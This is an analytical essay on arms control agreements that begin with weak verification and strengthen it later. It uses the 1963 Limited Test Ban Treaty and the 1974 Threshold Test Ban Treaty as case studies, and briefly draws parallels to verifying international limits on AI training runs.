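# Agreements that begin with weak verification and strengthen it later

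## Why sign an agreement before it can be fully checked

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Verification is how each party judges whether the others are complying. Several well-known agreements began with very little verification. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Washington had wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow had offered three, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026). In 1972 the same two governments signed an interim agreement, known as SALT I, that froze the building of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Neither sent inspectors, and both relied entirely on what they could observe from outside, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

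Some agreements that began with weak monitoring later gained much stronger monitoring, while others still have roughly what they started with. Governments that want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) would probably also have to start with weak monitoring if they signed an agreement now. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on the computations inside data centres today, but probably could after a few years of serious work. A state that wants limits sooner has to decide whether a poorly checked agreement is better than none. It might also seek a phased agreement, whose limits or monitoring change in stages.

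### What verification does

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, lists three objectives for verification. The first is to find evidence of a violation early enough to act on it. The second is to deter violations, partly through the risk of exposure and partly because hiding a weapons programme costs money and may make the hidden weapons less useful. The third is to reassure each side. In fifteen years of monitoring under START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear arms, each side learned a good deal about how the other ran its forces, and many analysts gave this as the main reason to continue monitoring.

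Some of the information comes from national technical means, which are systems such as satellites and seismometers that a state uses to monitor the other party without entering its territory. States run these systems for intelligence with or without an agreement. The phrase entered US–Soviet treaties in 1972, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in the 1980s that none of the treaties containing it had defined it. Declarations are a party's reports about itself, such as how many missiles it has and where it keeps them. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a site to check compliance.

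Declarations and inspections need the consent of the state under scrutiny. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) point out that a state which follows detailed inspection procedures exactly is already giving some evidence that it is keeping the agreement. But they consider judgement more important than instruments, because the same facts can lead to a public accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on relations between the two governments.

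No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so governments have to decide how much verification is enough. In the 1970s US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and replaced it with "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might call for a political response. *The Verification Issue*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, took the change to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection. In practice, the two standards were similar, because effective verification has usually also meant detecting a significant violation early enough to respond. When Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser, defended a missile treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of noticing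 a militarily meaningful deployment.

### When detection deters

A single inequality captures the deterrent part. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, loses L if the others catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If monitors detect cheating with probability p, then cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Compliance is the better choice when that figure is below zero, which rearranges to

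p > G/(G + L).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold, stated as a ceiling on the chance of escaping detection.

If the gain G is 1 and the penalty L is 4, the threshold is 1/5, so p has to exceed 0.2. Monitoring that misses three out of four violations is still good enough. If the gain rises to 16 and the penalty stays at 4, the threshold becomes 16/20, and p has to exceed 0.8. Raising the penalty to 64 would bring the threshold back down to 0.2, since it depends only on the ratio of gain to penalty.

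This gives one reason to sign early. A modest first limit offers little reward for cheating, so crude monitoring may be enough to protect it. Hiding one extra nuclear weapon gains a state much less if it is allowed a hundred than if it is allowed none. The extreme case is a limit that nobody wants to break. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads had no verification provisions, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told the Senate that it needed none because it wrote down cuts that both sides already intended to make. But if a phased agreement tightens its limits without improving its monitoring, p can end up below the threshold.

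The inequality treats L as given, but L is often uncertain. During the Cold War, many US analysts believed that Washington would lack the means or the will to respond even if it detected a violation. If L is zero, the threshold is 1 and no amount of monitoring can deter a violation.

This also leaves out how long detection takes. In another of Avenhaus's models, cheating is always discovered eventually, but the cheater's gain grows until then. With a gain of 16 a year and a penalty of 4, the cheater breaks even after three months. Monitors who need ten weeks to discover the cheating will therefore deter it, but monitors who need a year will not, even though they are certain to discover it.

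False alarms raise the threshold by making compliance less attractive. If a compliant state has a probability a of being wrongly accused and loses F when it is, the condition becomes p > (G + aF)/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 4, a one-in-four chance of a false accusation with a loss of 2 raises the required probability from 0.2 to 0.3. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what a violation is. SIPRI concluded that verification deters significant secret violations but does little against a party that stretches an ambiguous clause to see how the other side reacts.

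### Why states hold back access

Parties often choose not to raise p because inspections can reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this problem to explain why states rarely agree not to arm, even though such agreements would save both sides money. Fear of secret cheating does not explain it, because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

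In the model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. A deal has to satisfy two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring, enough that the monitored state would not gain by arming secretly. The security requirement sets a maximum, because what monitoring reveals must not give the monitoring state such an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the monitoring state's own intelligence already meets the minimum, the parties can do without inspections. Otherwise, they need inspections that bring monitoring between the minimum and the maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. Surprisingly, when openness does the monitored state no harm, a deal is always possible, however large the temptation to cheat, because that state can open up until it would no longer gain by cheating.

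The historical cases fit fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Checking armies would have required inspectors, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. In 1951 the CIA considered inspections of Soviet forces and concluded that the more thorough they were, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

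In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, inspectors could not rule out weapons programmes without also learning how to reach Saddam Hussein. The office that hid the programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were big enough to conceal serious weapons work. At the time, the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to sites tied to his security, and senior US officials took the obstruction as proof that it had something to hide.

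Governments can refuse or demand access for reasons other than secrecy. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* describes both superpowers making proposals that they knew the other would reject. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator at SALT I, wrote that President Nixon had told him to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviets offered to ban missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept this condition. Coe and Vaynman reply to accounts of this kind that domestic opponents can block agreements only because the trade-off usually rules out monitoring strong enough to satisfy them. That seems a good answer when the opponents are hawks who want certainty, but it is weaker when the government itself does not want the limit.

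Coe and Vaynman's theory is meant to explain which deals get made, but it can easily be extended to explain why monitoring might grow in phases. Suppose a deep cut needs a detection probability of 0.8, satellites provide 0.5, and the more secretive party will tolerate only enough access to reach 0.6. The parties can't agree to the deep cut, but they can agree to a shallower limit that needs only 0.4 and monitor it with satellites alone. They can then postpone the argument over inspectors until something lowers the required probability or raises the achievable one. Better sensors might do this, as might a trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying, or an inspection method that reveals less. US and Soviet negotiators found such a method for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), after Washington had decided that it could not accept its own earlier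 proposal for inspections anywhere at any time.

Some specialists have designed schemes that deliberately postpone verification. Podvig (2018), in *Deferred Verification*, assumes that nuclear-armed states will never give inspectors access to the uranium and plutonium in their deployed warheads. Glaser and Patton, in a paper also called *Deferred Verification*, describe the resulting scheme. A state divides its territory into an open part and a closed part that contains the weapons complex. It declares the total amount of bomb material in the closed part very precisely, and inspectors work almost entirely in the open part.

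The trade-off may be worse for AI in one respect. Daley imagines inspectors checking whether a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, stayed under an agreed size. They would want chip inventories and network records, from which they could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. Coe and Vaynman expect better technology to ease such problems. Daley worries that better tools also let inspectors extract more secrets from harmless-looking records, including those already in storage, so a state may grow less willing to share data as the other side's tools improve. No agreement has yet tested this.

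### Four ways monitoring can grow

States may improve their own means of verification while the treaty text stays the same. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites explain why SALT I succeeded after the 1964 talks on an arms freeze had failed. An agreement can protect such improvements even if it adds no inspections. In SALT I, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites, or to hide forces from them.

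The parties can also defer the verification protocol, the attached document that sets out how they will check compliance, or leave it unratified. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped the size of underground nuclear tests, went unratified for years. SIPRI observed in the mid-1980s that important verification provisions could not take effect until the treaty was ratified, although President Reagan had promised to respect its terms as long as Moscow did.

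An upgrade clause is treaty text that commits the parties to study, consider or adopt better monitoring later. A duty to adopt a method once it works constrains a government much more than a duty to consider one, which may only require attending a meeting.

A treaty can also contain a timetable. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to hand atomic energy over to an international authority in stages, giving up national control only as each stage of inspection began to work. Timetables can also loosen an agreement, as when a sunset clause ends a limit or a monitoring right on a set date. The INF Treaty's limits had no end date, but its on-site inspections stopped in May 2001 under the treaty's own terms, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argued that this left the treaty open to violation.

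### The hope and the fear

In a ratchet, a weakly monitored first agreement leads to stronger monitoring. Soviet diplomats argued for decades for something like this, with the ban settled first and the control worked out afterward. Semyon Tsarapkin, their ambassador at the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, complained that the Americans wanted to argue over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. SIPRI's chapter extends the comparison. An American might answer that shooting the bear is a waste if nothing will preserve the skin, but once both parties own a skin, they share an interest in preserving it as well as they can. Experience with a first agreement may also help. Former START inspectors sat on both delegations that negotiated its successor, New START, and used what they had learned to simplify the checks.

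Lock-in occurs when weak monitoring in a first agreement becomes permanent. A government that wants inspections has the most bargaining power before it signs, because afterwards the more secretive party already has the limits it wanted and can refuse any amendment. Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* adds that a badly verified agreement can create false security, because governments then pursue other precautions less urgently. As Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the programme. Designs that deliberately postpone checking carry a related danger. *Deferred Verification* (2021), a set of slides on the closed-territory scheme, raises the concern that cheating would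 become obvious only towards the end of disarmament, when one party suddenly emerged with a military advantage.

Monitoring under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and both sides stopped all verification but promised to stay within the limits. In September 2025, Moscow offered to keep observing the main limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he had replied to Moscow before the treaty lapsed.

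## The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where a distant observer could mistake a small explosion for an earthquake. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had spent most of the previous five years trying to agree on a ban on all tests. They settled for a partial ban that each could verify from outside the others' territory.

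Fallout had created the demand for a ban. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with the energy of about 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice the predicted amount. Its fallout contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958.

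### The Geneva talks

Soviet leaders first argued that a ban needed no verification arrangements. Premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to President Eisenhower in 1956 that other countries would record any nuclear explosion, so a government that cheated would expose itself. Eisenhower answered that outsiders could be sure of detecting tests of only the largest weapons, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

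In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. They wanted a technical study first, and that summer scientists from eight countries met in Geneva. The scientists agreed that tests could be detected from a distance by their sound waves, electromagnetic pulses, radioactive debris and seismic waves. They proposed about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships, each with some thirty specialists. They expected this network to detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests of at least five kilotons. All three powers hurried through a last round of tests, then stopped for nearly three years while their diplomats negotiated.

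The diplomats could not agree on an agenda because the Soviet side wanted to settle the ban before the controls and the Western side wanted the reverse. They swapped the order every two days, as Schmalberger recounts in *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1991). Moscow also wanted a veto over inspections, which it later gave up, and control posts run mainly by the host country.

### Telling a small test from an earthquake

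An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so every seismometer first records a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. This difference works well for telling explosions from earthquakes when the signal is strong. When the event is small, background vibration in the ground can hide the first movement, and the rest of the signal may not show which kind of event it was. The Geneva scientists had also based their conclusions on a single underground explosion, the American "Rainier" test of 1957.

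New data soon cast doubt on those conclusions. After more American underground tests in late 1958, the US Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear programmes reported that earthquakes would be harder to identify than the scientists had thought, and that small ones were much more common. Both findings implied more inspections. Soviet delegates called the announcement a diversion and refused to discuss it. The office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviet side challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error, Burr and Montford report.

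American scientists also worked out how a state might cheat. Albert Latter calculated that firing a bomb in the middle of a very large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker than usual. Decoupling was hardly practical for big bombs, but it gave opponents of a full ban an argument that was hard to refute.

In February 1960 the Western powers proposed to ban only the tests that they now thought the Geneva network could verify. These still included underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which experts of the 1960s took to mean roughly 15 kilotons in hard rock. According to Waldegrave (1989), in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*, the plan also included joint seismic research to lower the threshold. Moscow asked for a moratorium of four or five years on smaller tests in the meantime, and the West accepted a moratorium but not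 its proposed length. The result would have been a phased agreement with a programme for improving its own monitoring, an arrangement that the 1963 treaty lacked. On 1 May 1960, however, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the remaining points failed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

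### Three inspections or seven

In early 1959 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had suggested getting round the veto by allowing a small fixed number of inspections each year that the host could not refuse. The United States first asked for 28 and came down in steps to seven, but the Soviet Union never agreed to more than three.

For a time the American figure was 20 inspections a year, a fifth of the unidentified seismic events that officials expected on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events. If inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would have a 7 percent chance of finding a single secret test, and three visits a 3 percent chance. If the Soviet Union held ten secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 53 percent with seven visits and 27 percent with three. If a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, as in the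 earlier example, either quota would deter the series of ten tests but not a single test.

Real inspectors would probably have done better, because intelligence could help them choose which events to inspect and better seismology would leave fewer events unexplained. But the arithmetic doesn't establish seven as the right number. Kennedy would consider six or even five if the two sides agreed on how inspections would work. Daley seems right that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

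The two governments also misunderstood each other. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said Washington might accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean remembered mentioning only eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that inspections were unnecessary and that he had offered them only for the sake of agreement. According to a newspaper story in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the American and British ambassadors proposed pooling the quota in April 1963, with about 30 inspections spread over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

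Besides the number of inspections, the sides disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams and what kind of seismic event would justify a visit. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told Soviet negotiators in January 1963 that agreeing on a quota would be futile if other rules could block the inspections.

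Khrushchev's objection fits the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His concern had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society.

### Ten days in Moscow

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would not accept even one inspection. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, reported the conversation to Washington in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev compared American promises not to spy with a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

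Earlier in the conversation, Harriman had agreed to discuss, "as first step toward comprehensive ban", a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would need no inspections. The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. That spring, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the US government had maintained that it could detect tests in the air and the oceans from outside Soviet borders, but that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

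The West had already proposed partial bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev had called the 1961 version a "dishonest deal" because it would let the West improve its weapons underground, according to US records in an archive run by ICAAD, an advocacy group. Harriman guessed that by 1963 Khrushchev wanted to isolate China with a treaty that most countries would sign and China would not.

The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. This includes explosions for peaceful purposes, because nobody could reliably distinguish them from weapon tests. The treaty also forbids an underground explosion that causes "radioactive debris to be present" outside the borders of the state that sets it off. The clause on debris specifies no minimum amount and no method of measurement. It favours large countries, where debris has further to travel to reach a border.

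The treaty has no verification article and provides for no inspections, data exchange or commission to hear complaints. The parties relied on their own means of detection. The treaty has no end date. Any party can propose an amendment, but a majority of the parties, including all three original parties, must approve it, so each of those three has a veto.

### Watching from outside

The United States already had a monitoring system. In 1949, its aircraft had collected debris from the first Soviet test by flying downwind with paper filters. Such debris is very strong evidence because fission produces a mixture of radioactive isotopes that does not occur naturally, and their proportions help analysts date the explosion. However, collecting debris depends on the wind and can take days. Sensitive barometers on the ground detected the low-frequency pressure waves that large explosions send through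 the air, and underwater microphones detected explosions at sea. Seismic stations recorded underground tests, including those the treaty allowed.

Detecting tests in space was the newest problem. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered the military arguing that the Soviets could cheat by testing behind the moon. Vela, an American research programme begun in 1959, covered both seismic and satellite detection. The first pair of Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, about a week after the treaty took effect, with instruments to detect X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from an explosion in space. Later models also carried light sensors to detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which few natural events produce. The fireball flashes very briefly, dims as the shock wave hides it, and then brightens again for longer.

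This monitoring expanded because of a bargain in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, supported the treaty on the condition that the White House continue testing underground and improve the country's own means of monitoring. The other parties to the treaty had no right to enforce either promise.

The system never proved that a party had secretly tested in a banned environment, though it came close once. On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the remote ocean south of Africa. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, both parties to the treaty. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, partly because the satellite's two light sensors disagreed in a way they had not for known tests. The panel thought the more likely cause was sunlight reflected from debris after a tiny meteoroid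 struck the satellite. Several US intelligence analysts thought a nuclear test more likely. Aircraft searched for radioactive debris but found none that settled the question. The treaty had no agreed procedure for investigating such events, though one might have helped.

### Debris across borders

Underground explosions sometimes vented radioactive gas and dust through cracks to the surface. A Soviet test in January 1965 spread fallout over Japan, according to Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed*. In December 1970 the American Baneberry test in Nevada opened a fissure about 95 metres long and sent up a cloud that exposed 86 workers to radiation. Canadian authorities later detected particles from the test. Schmalberger reports that debris from about twelve Soviet tests and two or three American ones crossed a border between 1963 and 1986.

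Under the treaty, the probability of detection in the deterrence inequality was high, but the penalty was close to zero. US State Department officials privately described Soviet "technical violations", yet both governments observed a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise venting, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Both countries' tests had vented, and Washington in particular wanted to avoid public criticism of testing in general.

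### A first step or a release of pressure

Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step", and it reduced fallout as he had promised. Radioactive deposits fell rapidly after 1963, even though France and China never signed. France conducted about 50 more atmospheric tests by the mid-1970s, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

Testing continued underground. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), a Congressional Research Service report, lists 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests in all, using figures from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Roughly 520 of these 1,745 tests took place by the end of 1962 and about 1,220 afterwards, nearly all of them underground. That is about 40 a year until the last American test in 1992. The rate never returned to its 1962 peak, when the four nuclear powers of the time held 178 tests, but it was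 higher than the average before the treaty.

Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, accept that the treaty was a first step but argue that it also weakened public pressure for a full ban, because it removed the most visible and objectionable part of the arms race. Khrushchev expected something like this, and told Harriman that the ban would settle the public's worries about contamination while the arms race went on. Kennedy made matters worse by promising the Joint Chiefs, in return for their support, an aggressive underground testing programme and more money for the weapons laboratories.

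It is harder to show that the treaty delayed a full ban by decades, because a full ban was not available in July 1963. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer to allow inspections, and McNamara later wrote that Kennedy did not think two-thirds of the Senate would approve a comprehensive ban. Public anger about fallout had been intense since the mid-1950s and had produced a moratorium, but the moratorium collapsed. Refusing the partial treaty would have kept up the pressure, but it would also have meant more fallout, with no assurance of a better result.

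The stronger evidence for delay is what happened to the promise in the treaty's preamble, where the three powers said that they sought to end all test explosions "for all time" and were determined to continue negotiating. The US government later held that the preamble did not legally bind it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Later in the decade President Carter came close to agreement on a full ban but pulled back, persuaded that the United States needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable and develop new ones. Verification was not the deciding objection, which supports Schmalberger's suspicion that governments could use verification to hide a lack of political will. Governments also faced less pressure to agree to a full ban once fallout had largely gone.

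In 1988 six countries without nuclear weapons tried to use the amendment clause to extend the ban to underground tests. Enough parties supported them to force a conference, which met in January 1991, but the United States announced that it would block any amendment. A full ban opened for signature only in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and demand for new warheads had fallen, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

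## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's sixteen-year wait for its verification protocol

The 1963 ban did not cover underground tests. On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits each American or Soviet underground weapon test to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In the years that followed, both governments said they were keeping to the limit although neither had ratified the treaty, and officials and scientists in Washington argued over whether distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions well enough. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, by which time a new verification protocol allowed each side to put instruments in the ground beside the other's bombs.

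### Three weeks in Moscow

By the early 1970s both countries had nearly finished developing their most powerful warheads and had less need for very large tests. Nixon and Brezhnev also wanted something to sign at their summit, because an agreement on long-range missiles would not be ready. Their delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the limit on test size blank.

Soviet agencies had first wanted a graduated allowance, with one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The Soviet negotiators put the idea aside, partly because such a complex limit would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

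Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, report that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 and that Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, then raised the figure because the defence secretary would accept nothing below 150. A former aide to Kissinger later told a member of the Soviet delegation that the US military had wanted 600, and that the two foreign ministers had settled on 200 before Nixon asked for 150.

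Monitoring did not determine the 150-kiloton limit in either version. Van der Vink and Paine think the limit appealed to Washington because it barely affected the American weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, whereas the Soviet Union could test on the remote Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976, and both sides tested larger weapons before then. The United States tested prototypes at two to seven times the future limit, and the Soviet Union set off several explosions of 500 kilotons or more. This weakened the treaty as arms control but made it easier to monitor. Each side assumed that the other already had the data it needed for its next generation of weapons and so would gain little from a secret test slightly above 150 kilotons.

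### The first protocol

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), has only five articles. Each party relies on its own national technical means of verification, promises not to interfere with the other's, and agrees to answer inquiries. The parties also agree to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground weapon tests.

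The original protocol added an exchange of data. Each side would declare the boundaries and geology of its test sites, test nowhere else, and report the coordinates of each test afterwards. For every geologically distinct testing area, it would also give the yield, date, time, depth and location of two explosions, which the other side could use to calibrate its seismometers. The two governments had never before agreed to share data on their testing programmes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). But neither would be able to confirm the yields the other declared.

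Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for just under 150 kilotons may exceed that limit. The Soviet side raised this problem in 1974, and the two governments later agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such breaches would still cause concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* adds that Washington told Moscow it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a deliberate pattern.

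### Explosions for peaceful purposes

The treaty did not cover explosions for industry. The Soviet Union carried out 124 of these, for purposes that included creating gas storage, stimulating oil fields and putting out burning wells. An explosion that excavates a canal can also test a bomb design, so the two countries spent about a year and a half negotiating a companion agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. The United States had carried out its last industrial explosion in 1973, so in practice the talks were about Soviet explosions.

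President Ford and Brezhnev signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976. It applies the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit to any single peaceful explosion. A group of explosions fired together may total 1,500 kilotons if the other side can identify each one and measure its yield. The negotiators distinguished peaceful explosions from weapon tests by location, so any explosion at a weapons test site counts as a weapon test.

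Peaceful explosions took place far from the test sites, in areas where nobody had studied how seismic waves travel. The protocol therefore allowed foreign observers to attend any group explosion planned to exceed 150 kilotons in total, and to measure its shock wave in the ground. They could not approach the device or seek information about its design. The Soviet Union had accepted on-site measurement in principle by 1976, ten years before the United States made it the central issue in the dispute over weapon tests. This fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since observers could presumably learn fewer secrets at an oil field than at a weapons range.

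### Observed but not ratified

Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976, and that year each government announced it would observe the limit pending ratification. President Carter then set the treaties aside because he wanted a complete ban. His administration feared that opponents in the Senate would attach conditions to the threshold treaty that would block the complete ban. The Reagan administration opposed any further restriction on testing and said it could not verify compliance with the threshold limit.

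The 1974 protocol prolonged the delay because it required each side to hand over its calibration data only on ratification. Without those data, American estimates of Soviet yields remained uncertain, and that uncertainty became the main argument against ratifying. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

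### Reading a yield from a seismogram

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first measure the explosion's magnitude from the P wave, the compressional wave that usually reaches a station first. If A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, and T is the length of one cycle of the wave in seconds, then the magnitude is

mb = log(A/T) + C,

where the logarithm is to base 10 and C corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. They average the results from many stations, because local geology can strengthen or weaken the wave.

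The second step converts magnitude into yield, using explosions whose yields are already known. For the Shagan River area in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union held most of its largest tests after 1976, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, derived the relation

mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y,

with the yield Y in kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a test at the legal limit should have a magnitude of 6.2. Small errors in magnitude matter a good deal. An error of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third.

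In the 1970s, the United States had no formula specific to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan for estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude. The formula it used was based on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs much of the energy of a passing P wave. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. An explosion there produces a larger magnitude than the same explosion in Nevada, so analysts have to subtract a "bias correction" from the magnitude before using a formula based on Nevada.

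The Office of Technology Assessment, a technical agency of the US Congress, put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Much of the evidence came from comparing P waves with surface waves, which travel along the ground and largely avoid the hot mantle. Measurements of heat flow and of other seismic waves also indicated a difference. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (Sykes and Cifuentes, 1984) had already used surface waves to confirm a large bias.

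If the true bias is 0.35 and analysts ignore it, they will overestimate every yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.79), or about 2.8, and a legal test of 150 kilotons will look like one of about 416. The same test would look like 360 kilotons with a bias of 0.3 and 480 with a bias of 0.4. The United States had seen this error at home in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device exploded in Alaska.

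### Scatter and the chance of being caught

Correcting the bias still leaves random error. In 1974 American officials estimated that their method had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, meaning that if the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough because they expected to notice any sustained programme of testing above the limit and thought that a single undetected test would gain the Soviet Union little.

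Using several kinds of wave reduces the random error. If three independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of two, combining them gives a factor of about 1.5. In Nevada, where American scientists knew the true yields, P waves alone gave an uncertainty factor of 1.45, and a weighted average of three methods reduced it to 1.33.

The value of greater precision depends on how monitors treat false alarms. Suppose they accuse the other side only when an estimate is so high that a legal 150-kiloton test would produce one at least that high only one time in forty. If the uncertainty is a factor of two, they have to wait for an estimate of 300 kilotons. The table gives the chance that a single illegal test would lead to an accusation, assuming the monitors have already corrected the bias.

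| Uncertainty factor | Accuse above | Chance of catching 200 kilotons | Chance of catching 300 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 kilotons | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 kilotons | 28% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 57% | over 99% |

A state planning a series of tests would face much worse odds. Even with an uncertainty factor of two, five tests at 300 kilotons would give monitors a 97 percent chance of at least one estimate above their line. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that small differences in random error hardly matter for deterrence, because a cheater cannot predict the direction of the error. That is reasonable for repeated cheating or large violations, but for one test at 200 kilotons, the difference between a factor of 1.5 and one of 1.3 is considerable.

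### The charge of cheating

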